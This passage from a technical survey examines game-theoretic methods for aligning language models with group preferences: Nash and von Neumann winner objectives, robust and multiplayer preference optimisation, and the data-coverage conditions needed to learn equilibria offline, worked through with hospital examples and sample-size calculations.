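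These gains are hard to attribute to the Nash target. GPT-4o wrote the model answers, scored the training replies, served as the opponent and judged the result. The researchers also trained each configuration only once. In a separate set of runs, leaving GPT-4o's replies out of the training data lowered Llama's score by about 7 points, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to write like a stronger model. Mistral's average reply also grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506, and the length adjustment may not correct well for changes that large. When a larger open-weight model scored the training replies, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%, although GPT-4o still judged the result.

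A more basic problem is that GPT-4o gives each reply a single score, so the training pairs for a prompt cannot form a cycle. The practical method therefore discards the information that motivated using a preference game. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cyclic preferences or evaluate the average of the policies across rounds, which is the policy the convergence guarantee applies to.

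Zhou and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because their preference model compares two replies directly. They trained small Gemma models and treated a fine-tuned Gemma classifier as the true preference. The classifier preferred EGPO's replies to the reference policy's about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Nash-MD. In direct comparisons with Nash-MD, EGPO won 53% to 56% of the time, depending on the checkpoints. Another method, MPO, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD head to head. This is not a majority cycle, although Zhou and colleagues call it non-transitive, because both methods beat the reference. It also doesn't rule out a single reward, because the win rates are averages over many replies. A single reward could produce the same pattern if Nash-MD's replies were slightly worse than MPO's a little over half the time and much better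 the rest of the time.

### Learning the game from several groups' comparisons

So far, the payoff has been the preference of a randomly chosen person, so groups count in proportion to their share of the population or of the labels. Zhong and colleagues keep the groups separate for longer. Their pessimistic von Neumann winner works from offline data as follows:

- For each group, prompt and pair of replies, it calculates a margin: wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons.
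- It averages the margins over the groups, giving each group equal weight.
- It subtracts a penalty, b = √(2 log(4MSA²/δ) / n_min), from the margin in each direction. M is the number of groups, S the number of prompts, A the number of replies and δ the permitted chance of failure. n_min is the number of comparisons of that pair by whichever group compared it least.
- For each prompt, it solves the game with the penalised margins, using linear programming.

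In the cyclic example, giving each of the three groups equal weight makes every margin 1/3, so the policy gives each reply a third of the time. The group weights do not depend on how many labels each group supplied.

The penalty makes the policy randomize between replies when data are scarce. Suppose patients and clinicians judge two replies, and A's average margin over B is 0.2. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is about √(12.9 / n_min). If each group has compared the pair more than 323 times, the penalty is below 0.2 and the policy always answers A. With only 100 comparisons from patients, the penalty is 0.36, and the policy answers A 78% of the time and B 22%. More labels from clinicians would not change the penalty.

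This penalty is stricter than it needs to be, because it rises slightly with the number of groups, M, while the sampling error of an average over M equally sampled groups shrinks. A less cautious version could use the groups' combined sample size and still be valid.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rival beats the learned policy by a margin of more than

ε = 8A · log(4MSA²/δ) · √(C*/n)

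where n is the number of comparisons per group. C* measures coverage, and it is large if the data rarely compare the equilibrium's replies with some alternative. For three replies, three groups, one prompt and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 7.68. Getting ε down to 0.1, so that no rival is preferred more than 55% of the time, takes about 3.4 million × C* comparisons per group. In the equally weighted cyclic example, with every pair compared equally often, C* is 1, so the three groups would need about 10 million comparisons between them to choose among three replies to one prompt.

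For the same example, a direct calculation gives a requirement about 180 times smaller than the theorem's, so the theorem's number is a poor basis for planning data collection. The policy's error is at most twice the largest penalty, so a penalty of 0.05 is enough, which takes about 6,100 comparisons of each pair, or 18,400 per group. Developers can also calculate a guarantee from the labels they have collected, because the value of the penalised game is a lower bound on how well the policy does against any rival. In the example with 100 patient comparisons, that value is −0.12, so no rival is preferred to the policy more than about 56% of the time.

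The theorem is more useful for showing how the data requirement grows with the size of the problem. Going from 3 groups to 300 multiplies the requirement per group by 2.6, but going from 3 replies to 30 multiplies it by 256, even if C* stays the same. Because the requirement depends on C*, the data must also compare the equilibrium's replies with every alternative, which is broader coverage than maximising a welfare function requires.

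The method treats every prompt as a separate game and learns nothing about one prompt from another. A hospital could use it to choose among a few standard replies to common questions, but not to train a model on free text, where almost every prompt is new.

Zhong and colleagues also show that, if each group's preferences are transitive, the policy rarely gives a reply when there is another that all the groups like at least as much. Their upper bound on the probability of such a reply falls only as the inverse fourth root of the number of comparisons.

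Their simulation has two groups and three replies, with one group supplying twice as many comparisons as the other. The method's shortfall went to zero as the data grew, while a version that pooled all the labels kept a permanent gap. This confirms that unequal sample sizes can distort a pooled game, but the simulation could not have contained a cycle. Both groups follow a Bradley–Terry model, and with two such groups of equal weight, the average preference always favours the reply with the higher total reward. A third group would make cycles possible. Similarly, if the hospital's patients and clinicians each fit a Bradley–Terry model and count equally, the preference game selects whatever maximises their average reward, with all that rule's drawbacks for a group that does badly.

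### Preferences that might be wrong or might change

Zhong and colleagues' penalty allows for sampling error only. The preferences could also differ from the estimates because the wrong people supplied the labels or because the users changed after deployment. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, published in October, let an adversary alter the preferences within a budget ρ that the developers choose:

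max over π of min over π′ and over P within ρ of the estimate of J(π, π′; P)

The result is the policy with the best worst case. With a separate range for each pair of replies and no KL penalty, this would be the same calculation as for the pessimistic von Neumann winner, except that developers would choose the ranges instead of deriving them from sample sizes. Ahmed and colleagues set one total limit for all pairs, so the adversary can use all of it on the majority that is easiest to overturn.

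A shared budget is more realistic but much harder to handle, because the exact problem involves minimising a concave function, which is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an approximation with four players: the policy, its rival, the adversary and a variable that penalises the adversary's use of its budget. After T updates, the average policy's gap from the robust optimum is at most on the order of 1/√T, plus an approximation error that is absent in some games. Like the pessimistic method, this one covers a fixed list of replies for each prompt.

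They first tried the idea on 60 artificial three-reply cycles in which one majority was very slim, between 51.5% and 54%, and the other two were large. When the adversary's budget matched the one the policy had trained for, the robust policy's worst case was better than the ordinary equilibrium's in all 60 games, by an average of 0.016 to 0.049 depending on the budget. But policies trained for a large budget did worse than the ordinary equilibrium when the preferences barely changed.

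A second test, on continuations of film reviews, used three annotator groups that preferred detailed, concise and balanced text respectively. Scoring rules rather than people generated these preferences. The researchers trained on an equal mixture of the groups and tested on other mixtures. One group could have up to about half the weight in the mildest test and up to about four-fifths in the harshest. The combined preferences favoured the robust policy under 77% to 99% of the mixtures. This figure measures how often the robust policy won, not by how much, so its advantages could be tiny. The mixtures also never gave one group all the weight, which would be the relevant test for a hospital worried about how patients alone would fare.

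In a third test, three language models not used in training judged summaries. The robust policy's summaries won in five of six configurations, with win rates of 58% to 73%, and nearly tied in the sixth.

### More than two players

Training against several rival policies might work better than training against one, and the rivals might even represent different groups. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a game in which each policy's objective is to do well against all the others. In the main version, the opponents are earlier checkpoints of the same model. The model generates replies, a reward model picks the better of each pair, and training raises the odds of the better reply relative to a weighted average of the odds under the earlier checkpoints. With suitable settings and the reference policy as the only opponent, the method reduces to DPO.

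In another version, three policies train against one another, each with its own reward model. The table shows the results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. INPO is an earlier Nash method. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in per cent, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.2 | 45.0 | 6.49 |
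| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer, earlier checkpoints | 57.3 | 52.3 | 7.03 |
| Multiplayer, ArmoRM reward | 57.6 | 50.9 | 7.52 |
| Multiplayer, Skywork reward | 56.0 | 50.3 | 7.40 |
| Multiplayer, Athene reward | 59.6 | 51.2 | 7.07 |

The multiplayer policies generally score higher, most clearly on Arena-Hard. The main version's 1.2-point lead over INPO on AlpacaEval means little, since Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of a raw win rate on that benchmark at up to 1.9 points. Wu and colleagues also highlight that their method was the only one to score above zero on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where it solved one of 30 problems (3.33%).

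The extra players probably don't improve the target itself. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that when each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, the two-player solution is already an equilibrium of the larger game. No policy can beat the von Neumann winner more than half the time, so no policy can average more than half when every opponent plays it. Extra opponents may still make training smoother, which would be enough to explain better scores.

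The opponents do not represent human groups either. Earlier checkpoints are just older versions of the model. The version with three reward models comes closer, because each player has its own standard of quality, but those reward models do not represent identified groups such as patients or clinicians. It also produces three policies instead of one compromise, and Wu and colleagues' convergence guarantee does not apply once the players' preferences differ. Their benchmark scores come from a single judge, so they cannot show whether one evaluator gained at another's expense. The other language-model experiments on preference games described here also lacked evaluation labels from identified human groups. A classifier judged EGPO's replies, GPT-4o judged Direct Nash Optimization's, and the only groups in the robust experiments were scoring rules.

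### Offering several replies

Cai and Zheng add players for a different purpose. In their setting, the model offers k replies and the user picks a favourite. In the 60/40 example, the von Neumann winner always answers A, so a user who prefers B sees k copies of A. However large k is, 40% of people still prefer a rival that answers B.

The game has k + 1 players. Each submits one reply, and its payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that reply to all k others. If every player uses the same equilibrium policy, then by symmetry each reply is the favourite with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Because this is an equilibrium, no rival policy can get a higher payoff against the other k replies. So for any single rival reply, there is a probability of at least k/(k + 1) that a randomly chosen person does not prefer it to all k samples from the equilibrium policy. Cai and Zheng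 prove that no method can guarantee a higher probability in general.

In the 60/40 example with k = 2, and with identical replies sharing a win equally, the equilibrium policy answers A 80% of the time and B 20%. Two samples from this policy win two-thirds of the time against either reply, while two copies of A win 60% of the time against B. As k grows, the probabilities of A and B approach 60% and 40%, matching the groups' sizes. A single sample from the 80/20 policy is slightly worse than always answering A, winning 48% of the time against it.

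The other players here are copies of the same policy, so they don't represent groups either. The groups are in the population that judges the replies. The guarantee protects any large enough group by requiring the policy to include every reply that more than 1/(k + 1) of people like best, where k is the number of replies. With three replies, the threshold is a quarter of the population.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than in the two-player game. If gradient-based self-play converges, it reaches a symmetric equilibrium, but there is no general guarantee of convergence for k above 1.

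The approach also depends on who chooses. If a drafting model showed a clinician three replies to a patient's message, the clinician would very likely find one that suited them. The patient would receive only the reply the clinician picked, so the extra replies would serve the patient's preferences only as far as the clinician considered them.

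## Which comparisons the data must contain

To maximise a welfare function, developers need comparisons that cover what the best policy does. To find a Nash equilibrium between agents, they also need comparisons that show what each agent would get if it alone deviated from the equilibrium.

### Three levels of coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, study two agents with opposite interests and distinguish three conditions that a fixed dataset might meet:

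- Single-policy coverage: the data contain everything that happens when all agents follow an equilibrium.
- Unilateral coverage: the data also contain everything that happens when exactly one agent departs from that equilibrium, in any way, while the others keep to it.
- Uniform coverage: the data contain every joint action in every state.

If two agents' actions form the rows and columns of a table, and neither agent randomises at the equilibrium, single-policy coverage requires data on only the equilibrium cell. Unilateral coverage requires data on every cell in that cell's row and column, and uniform coverage requires data on the whole table. In the clinic, unilateral coverage would require the usual drafts with the usual checks, unusual drafts with the usual checks, and the usual drafts with unusual checks, but not unusual drafts with unusual checks.

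Coverage is also a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues measure it with a list of d features, ψ(s, a), for each state and joint action. They build two kinds of matrix from the data:

Σʳ = λI + Σ (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′)) (ψ(τ) − ψ(τ′))ᵀ

Σᴾₕ = λI + Σ [ ψ(sₕ, aₕ) ψ(sₕ, aₕ)ᵀ + ψ(s′ₕ, a′ₕ) ψ(s′ₕ, a′ₕ)ᵀ ]

The sums run over all comparisons of a trajectory τ with a trajectory τ′. The long list ψ(τ) joins together the features from all H steps, and λ is a positive constant that keeps the matrices invertible. The uncertainty about a feature list x is √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), written ‖x‖ with the matrix Σ⁻¹ as a subscript. It falls as the data vary more in the direction of x. The total uncertainty about a joint policy π is

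U(π) = E_π Σₕ [ ‖ψ̄ₕ(sₕ, aₕ)‖_(Σʳ)⁻¹ + ‖ψ(sₕ, aₕ)‖_(Σᴾₕ)⁻¹ ]

where ψ̄ₕ places the features in the part of the long list that belongs to step h and puts zeros elsewhere. Single-policy coverage is good if U(π*) is small at an equilibrium π*. Unilateral coverage is good if U(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) is small for every agent i and every policy πᵢ it might switch to, and uniform coverage is good if U(π) is small for every π.

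The measure has separate terms for rewards and transitions because a comparison gives different information about each. Every recorded trajectory shows which state followed which joint action, even if nobody labelled it. A label shows only which of two trajectories a group preferred overall. If both trajectories begin with the same draft, that draft's reward cancels out and the label gives no information about it. The data still contain two observations of what happened next. If expansive drafts always come with strict checks, the labels can show only their combined effect.

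Good reward coverage implies good transition coverage because, with these definitions, the transition uncertainty at a step is at most √2 times the reward uncertainty. The reverse does not hold. For example, a hospital with years of unlabelled logs could predict exactly how its agents behave without knowing what patients think of the results.

### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

Suppose the clinic's two booking agents, one for patients and one for clinicians, can each send a request early or late. The table gives the patients' share of the good slots in two possible games, and the clinicians get the rest. The payoffs come from a proof by Zhang and colleagues, but the clinic example is invented.

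| Patients' agent, clinicians' agent | First game | Second game | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, early | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Early, late | 1 | 0 | No |
| Late, early | 0 | 1 | No |
| Late, late | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the first game the diary gives priority to the earlier request, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to request early. In the second game a later request overrides an earlier one, so the only equilibrium is for both to request late. The data contain both outcomes and therefore cover the equilibrium of whichever game is real. But each group gets 0.5 from either outcome, so in both games every label is random with even odds, and it is impossible to distinguish the games from any number of such labels.

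Any policy must then do badly in at least one of the two games. Let p be the probability that the patients' agent requests early and q the probability that the clinicians' agent does. The patients' expected share is 0.5 + 0.5p − 0.5q in the first game and 0.5 − 0.5p + 0.5q in the second.

In the first game, each agent does best by always requesting early. Switching to that strategy would gain the patients' agent 0.5(1 − p) and the clinicians' agent 0.5(1 − q), so the Nash gap is 1 − (p + q)/2. In the second game, each agent does best by always requesting late. Switching to that would gain them 0.5p and 0.5q respectively, so the Nash gap is (p + q)/2. The two gaps add up to 1 whatever p and q are, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

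The booking data lack both kinds of deviation. Cui and Du show that missing just one can make it impossible to identify the equilibrium. In their example, the first agent picks a row of a two-by-two table and wants a high number, while the second picks a column and wants a low one. The top row is 0.25 and 0.5, and the bottom right cell is 0.75. The data lack the bottom left cell, which is 0 in one game and 1 in the other. The equilibrium is the top left cell in the first game and the bottom right cell in the second. The same data fit both games, and for any pair of strategies the Nash gaps in the two games add up to at least 0.5. The gap is therefore at least 0.25 in one of the games, however much data there is.

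Unilateral coverage is therefore necessary in the worst case, because if a condition allows even one deviation to be missing, there is some game on which every method fails. Cui and Du's learner sees the rewards themselves, so the problem arises even without labels. Their example also works when the second agent sees the first one's move, as a checker sees a draft. They prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient for two agents with opposite interests, and Zhang and colleagues prove the same for several agents with separate rewards learned from comparisons.

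A single agent does not face this problem because, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, it is enough for the data to cover the best policy. If one planner chose both requests to maximise the patients' share, and the data covered a best joint action, no unseen action could give the patients more than 0.5, so the planner could safely choose either observed outcome. In the game, knowing that the data cover an equilibrium shows only that one of the observed outcomes is stable, not which one. A pessimistic method can ignore unseen actions when it looks for a high reward, but to confirm that an outcome is stable, it must check whether an agent would gain by switching to one of them.

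The single-agent argument also works for a team whose agents all receive the same reward. If the data cover the best joint policy, a pessimistic method can find a policy whose reward is within a small ε of the maximum, so no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own part of the policy. Developers need unilateral coverage when the agents' rewards differ, or when the data cover only an equilibrium that is not the best one.

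### Counting the comparisons

Suppose five agents each choose among ten actions in a one-step game, and the equilibrium is pure, meaning that no agent randomises. Unilateral coverage requires the equilibrium plus nine deviations for each agent, or 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 joint actions. Uniform coverage requires all 10⁵. The difference grows quickly with the number of agents, because each additional agent adds nine joint actions to unilateral coverage but multiplies the number needed for uniform coverage by ten.

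| Agents with ten actions each | Joint actions for unilateral coverage | Joint actions for uniform coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 100 |
| 3 | 28 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 46 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 91 | 10 billion |

A comparison gives only a difference in reward, so the comparisons also have to link the joint actions. Linking 46 joint actions takes at least 45 comparisons, and the simplest way is to compare each deviation with the equilibrium. Uniform coverage would require linking all 100,000 joint actions, which takes at least 99,999 comparisons.

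If each agent has its own group, one label per comparison is enough. The patients' agent must not be able to raise the patients' reward by deviating, so only patients need to judge its deviations. Each of the five groups supplies nine labels, for a total of 45. In Zhang and colleagues' data format, every group labels every comparison, which would require 225 labels.

If the agents instead share an objective that combines three groups, all three groups must judge each deviation to determine whether it would raise the objective. This requires at least 3 × 45 = 135 labels.

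People's choices are noisy, so estimating a single preference probability to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 labels. At that precision, one prompt needs about 17,000 labels instead of 45, or about 52,000 instead of 135.

Features can lower these numbers if the rewards of some joint actions predict the rewards of others. For example, if each reward were the sum of separate contributions from the five agents' actions, the 46 joint actions would determine the rewards of all 100,000, up to a constant. But each agent's best action would then be the same whatever the others did, so there would be little reason to treat the problem as a game. The booking data would still be insufficient under this assumption, because both booking games have this additive form.

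Mixed equilibria, in which agents randomise, need more data. If each of the five agents randomises between two of its ten actions, the equilibrium produces 2⁵ = 32 joint actions. Deviations by one agent at a time add 5 × 8 × 2⁴ = 640, for a total of 672. With three actions each, the total is 3,078. If every agent sometimes uses all ten actions, unilateral coverage includes all 100,000 joint actions, the same as uniform coverage. Rare combinations still need fewer samples, because they affect the agents' values less.

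### When several groups share an objective

Zhang and colleagues allow one group per agent, so their theorem does not cover a reward that averages several groups. A short calculation shows what such a reward would need. Measure every reward relative to the same reference action, and let e_m be the largest error in group m's estimated reward for a particular joint action. With M groups, the error in the average is at most

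(e₁ + … + e_M) / M ≤ max over m of e_m

The worst-covered group therefore limits how accurate the averaged reward can be. Suppose the reward estimates are off by at most 0.05 for patients, 0.05 for clinicians and 0.6 for pharmacists, who have hardly judged this action. The average could then be off by up to 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Knowing the other two groups' rewards exactly would only reduce that to 0.2.

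Averaging across groups reduces random sampling errors because they partly cancel, but the error for a group that was never asked does not cancel. Averaging does not help with an egalitarian objective, which could be wrong by the full 0.6 if the pharmacists are the worst-off group.

An agent's gain from deviating is the difference between two values, so an error of e in each value can change the estimated gain by up to 2e. To keep errors small wherever they matter for an equilibrium, each group's comparisons must provide unilateral coverage on their own. Extra labels from patients cannot make up for missing labels from pharmacists. The groups can still share transition data, because what the agents do next does not depend on who later judges the result.

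### A problem with the uncertainty measure

The measure U is flawed when applied to comparisons. In a one-step game with one-hot features (a separate feature for each joint action), comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards, but U is defined as if they should.

Suppose the data contain n comparisons between the two observed outcomes in the booking example. The reward part of U for either outcome is

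√( 1/(2λ) + 1/(2(λ + 2n)) )

Zhang and colleagues set λ = 1 in their theorem, so the uncertainty starts at 1 and falls towards 0.71 as n grows, but never below it. If the comparisons link N joint actions, the limit is 1/√N, or about 0.15 for 46 joint actions. Their bound on the Nash gap multiplies this uncertainty by a factor of order √d, and with one-hot features d is at least N. The bound, as written, therefore cannot approach zero even if the data cover everything. This flaw also affects their formal impossibility theorem, which assumes that the uncertainty about the equilibrium can be arbitrarily small.

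The solution is to choose a reference joint action a₀ that the data contain and measure the uncertainty about ψ(a) − ψ(a₀) instead of ψ(a). In the booking example, the reward part becomes √(2/(λ + 2n)), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Using differences loses no needed information, because the Nash gap does not depend on the overall level of the rewards. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) already use differences in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* when they apply their own measure to linear Bradley–Terry rewards.

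The counterexample still holds after the repair. With "both early" as the reference, the data cover both observed outcomes to any desired precision, as the theorem assumes. But in both games the labels are still equally likely to go either way, and the two Nash gaps still add up to 1.

### Coverage around an unknown equilibrium

Unilateral coverage is defined around an equilibrium, but developers collect the data to find one. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, call this circularity the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". Single-agent learning has a milder version of the problem, since nobody knows the best policy in advance there either. A game may also have several equilibria, each with its own set of deviations.

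The theorems hold despite this circularity. If the data cover an equilibrium, the learning method's guarantee applies even if the method isn't told which one. But the circularity makes data collection hard to plan. A hospital could guess that its agents will settle on cautious drafts and light checks, pay people to judge every deviation from that, and then find that the only equilibrium is a different combination, when the offline setting no longer lets it collect more judgments.

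### Covering only the tempting deviations

Some deviations are so clearly bad that a rough estimate is enough to dismiss them. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, use this to weaken the requirement for games with many agents and observed rewards. Their method works out the range of values that the data allow for each policy. Write Δᵢ(π) for the width of agent i's range under π. Apart from an error term for imperfect function approximation, the most that any agent could gain by deviating from the learned policy is at most

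max over i of min over πᵢ of [ Δᵢ(π*) + Δᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) + shortfallᵢ(πᵢ) ]

The shortfall is the difference between the upper end of the range for πᵢ and the highest upper end of any deviation's range. The bound is small if the data cover the equilibrium and the agent's optimistic best response, which is the deviation whose range has the highest upper end. Other deviations can have wide ranges as long as their upper ends are lower.

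If the data cover the optimistic best response poorly, the bound can use a different deviation. Suppose an agent's value at the equilibrium is between 0.64 and 0.66. One deviation could be worth anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and another is worth between 0.62 and 0.66. The first deviation gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42. The second gives 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10, because its range is only 0.04 wide and its upper end is only 0.04 below the first deviation's.

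Zhang, Bai and Jiang give an example with two agents and three actions each. The first agent tries to maximize the payoff and the second to minimize it. (The paper swaps these aims, but its stated equilibrium is correct only this way round.) The payoff is 0.5 at the equilibrium, 0.25 if the first agent deviates and 0.75 if the second does. Suppose half the samples are of the equilibrium, each of the four deviations makes up 0.1%, and the goal is a gap of 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound based on unilateral coverage requires 10 million samples, while the adaptive bound requires 20,000. About a thousand samples are enough to show that the deviations are bad, and the rest are used to measure the equilibrium accurately.

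The adaptive condition cannot help in the booking example because an unseen deviation could have any payoff from 0 to 1, which always makes it the optimistic best response. Even where the condition reduces the amount of data needed, it is no easier to check in advance because it still refers to the unknown equilibrium.

### Coverage for preference games

In a preference game, the deviations are rival policies. Ye and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio that compares the learned preference model's squared error when the equilibrium policy meets the worst possible rival with its average squared error on the data. They liken this ratio to unilateral coverage, because one player keeps to the equilibrium while the other can play any policy. They also derive a refined condition similar to the adaptive one.

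They doubt that real datasets meet either condition. In one RLHF run that they cite, the trained model gave its responses, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times the probability that the original model did. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model. A dataset of responses written by one of these models would contain almost nothing that the other was likely to write.

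These figures probably overstate the problem. They measure overlap between exact texts, and a preference model can judge a new response that resembles old ones. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on a fixed set of comparisons beat the model it started from 88% of the time. A model that collected new comparisons over three rounds then beat the fixed-data model 78% of the time. The second model also used more labels, and the preference model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage.

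### Coverage around a known reference

Chen and Zhang avoid the circularity by defining coverage around a reference policy that the developers already have, such as the current version of each agent. The data must cover every case in which one agent does anything while the others follow the reference. Formally, no joint action may be more than C times as likely in such a case as in the data.

Developers can design data that meets this condition by repeatedly picking one agent, having it choose an action at random and letting the others behave as usual. With five agents and ten actions each, C is at most 50. The hospital would need to know only how its agents behave now, not anything about the equilibrium.

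The method still has to connect the reference to the equilibrium, which it does with a KL penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, each agent's probability for any action is then within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference probability. A second paper on general-sum games, *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), gives an error bound for a Nash equilibrium that contains this factor once per agent, or e^(m/β) for m agents. With β = 1, the combined factor is about 7 for two agents and 148 for five. With β = 0.1 and five agents, it is about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

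Reference-anchored coverage is thus most useful when the penalty is strong. A strong penalty also keeps the agents close to their existing behaviour, so the penalised equilibrium may be far from an equilibrium of the original game. A KL penalty alone does not remove the circularity. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) uses one in two-player zero-sum games and still assumes unilateral coverage around the unknown equilibrium.

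The booking data also fail the new condition. If the reference is for both agents to request early, the data would have to include cases where just one of them requests late. Developers therefore still need to collect deviations under the new condition, though different ones.

Covering "anything at all" is hard with language models, because an agent's possible actions include every text it could write. Choosing actions at random works when an agent has ten standard replies, but not when it writes free text. For free text, developers would have to rely on a reward model that generalises between similar texts. Both of Chen and Zhang's papers assume one-step games in which the learner sees noisy rewards, so their guarantees do not directly apply to agents that act over several steps and learn from comparisons.

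## Learning an equilibrium from incomplete data, and how many samples it takes

Even when the data cover an equilibrium, a learning method must account for how reliable each of its estimates is. Pessimistic methods assume the worst about anything the data cover poorly. Other methods use a KL penalty to keep the agents close to behaviour in the data. Developers who can still ask people for labels can also collect the missing comparisons.

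### Minimising the worst-case Nash gap

The algorithm behind Zhang and colleagues' theorem on unilateral coverage is called surrogate minimisation. It covers several agents with one source of feedback each, in a game with H steps. Nobody can calculate the true Nash gap without knowing the rewards, so the algorithm calculates an upper bound on it as follows:

1. Fit each agent's reward to its labels by maximum likelihood.
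2. Build a confidence set around each fit, and find the lowest and highest reward it allows for every state and joint action.
3. For a candidate joint policy, work backwards from the last step to get a low estimate of each agent's value. Use the lowest rewards, and subtract a penalty wherever the data show few transitions.
4. Work backwards again to get a high estimate of each agent's best response. This time use the highest rewards, add a bonus instead of a penalty, and let the agent pick its best action while the others keep to the candidate policy.
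5. Subtract the low estimate from the high one for each agent, and add up the differences.

The output is the joint policy with the smallest total. If the confidence sets contain the true rewards and the transition penalties are large enough, each policy's total is at least as large as its Nash gap.

In the booking game from the previous section, for example, suppose an earlier request wins the good slots, and the clinicians get whatever share the patients do not. Suppose also that the data cover the equilibrium, where both agents request early, and each agent's deviation from it.

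| Patients' agent, clinicians' agent | Patients' share, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Early, early | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Early, late | 0.9 to 1 |
| Late, early | 0 to 0.1 |
| Late, late | 0 to 1 |

If both agents request early, each one's low estimate is 0.45 and its best response is worth at most 0.55. The gap is 0.1 per agent, so the total is 0.2. The total is 0.65 if only one requests early and 2 if both request late. Randomising does not bring the total below 0.2, so the algorithm finds the equilibrium.

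Now suppose the data contain only the two outcomes where the agents match, each with a range of 0.45 to 0.55. The smallest total is then 1.1, and "both early" ties with "both late". Further comparisons of the same two outcomes can lower the total only to 1. The algorithm still cannot find the equilibrium, but the developers can tell from the large total that their data are inadequate. They could not tell this from the definition of unilateral coverage, because it refers to an equilibrium they do not know.

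The total can also be too conservative. In the first case, the data are enough to prove that "both early" is an equilibrium, because an agent gets at least 0.45 by staying and at most 0.1 by deviating. The total is still 0.2 because the algorithm scores the same outcome at 0.55 in one estimate and 0.45 in the other. A method that used the same candidate rewards for both estimates would give a total of zero.

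A more serious drawback is that the algorithm favours whichever equilibrium the data cover best. In the earlier game, two agents with a shared reward both get 0.6 from an old template or 0.8 from a new one. A hospital's records might narrow the first value to between 0.58 and 0.62, but the second only to between 0.7 and 0.9. The totals are 0.08 and 0.4, so the algorithm selects the old template, even though the data show that the new one is better. Developers could instead cap the total and choose the policy with the highest guaranteed welfare among those within the cap.

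### Why the proof uses unilateral coverage

The learned policy has the smallest total of any policy, so its Nash gap is at most the total for an equilibrium π*. Each agent's part of that total splits into three differences:

(high estimate of best response − true best response) + (true best response − true value of π*) + (true value of π* − low estimate)

The middle difference is zero because π* is an equilibrium. The last difference is small if the data cover π*, and the first is small if the data cover what happens when one agent deviates and the others follow π*. The sum does not depend on what happens when two agents deviate together, so the data do not have to cover that case.

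Adding up the errors for m agents gives

Nash gap ≤ 4m · max over i and πᵢ of E Σₕ [ C_P ‖ψ(sₕ, aₕ)‖ + C_r ‖ψ̄ₕ(sₕ, aₕ)‖ ]

where agent i follows πᵢ and the others follow π*. The two norms are the transition and reward uncertainties from the previous section. Up to logarithms, C_P is of order dH and C_r of order √(dH), for d features. Zhang and colleagues print the constant as 4, but the last step of their proof drops the sum over agents, and the argument supports only 4m. The factor m comes from defining the Nash gap as a sum. If the algorithm minimised the largest single difference instead of the total, the constant 4 would be correct for the most that any one agent could gain.

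If a fixed share of the data covers each relevant direction, both uncertainties shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the gap then takes four times as many comparisons. For rewards, this rate requires measuring uncertainty about differences, as explained earlier.

The stated order of C_r omits a factor that arises from learning from comparisons. When one trajectory is much better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the reward difference. At a difference of 5, the logistic curve is about 38 times flatter than at zero. Total rewards can differ by up to H, so a guarantee for every possible game needs a factor that grows exponentially with H.

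The earlier example, with five agents and ten actions each, needed 45 comparisons and about 385 labels for each comparison. When opinion is nearly even, this leaves an error of about 0.2 in each reward difference. For a single prompt, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 69,000 labels in total, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 277,000.

Finding the policy with the smallest total is the harder problem. With perfect data, a policy's total equals its Nash gap, so minimising it means computing a Nash equilibrium, and no efficient algorithm for that is known. Calculating the total for a given policy is much easier, at least when each agent has few actions. Developers could therefore train a team with a faster method and use the total to check the result.

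### Replacing pessimism with a KL penalty

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games*, by Chen and Zhang, removes the confidence sets. Its first algorithm, General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE), fits each agent's reward function by least squares. It then computes a Nash equilibrium of the fitted game, with a KL penalty of weight β. For m agents with separate rewards in a one-step game, the Nash gap in the penalised game is at most of the order of

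(m/β) · C · e^(m/β) · log(|Q|/δ) / n

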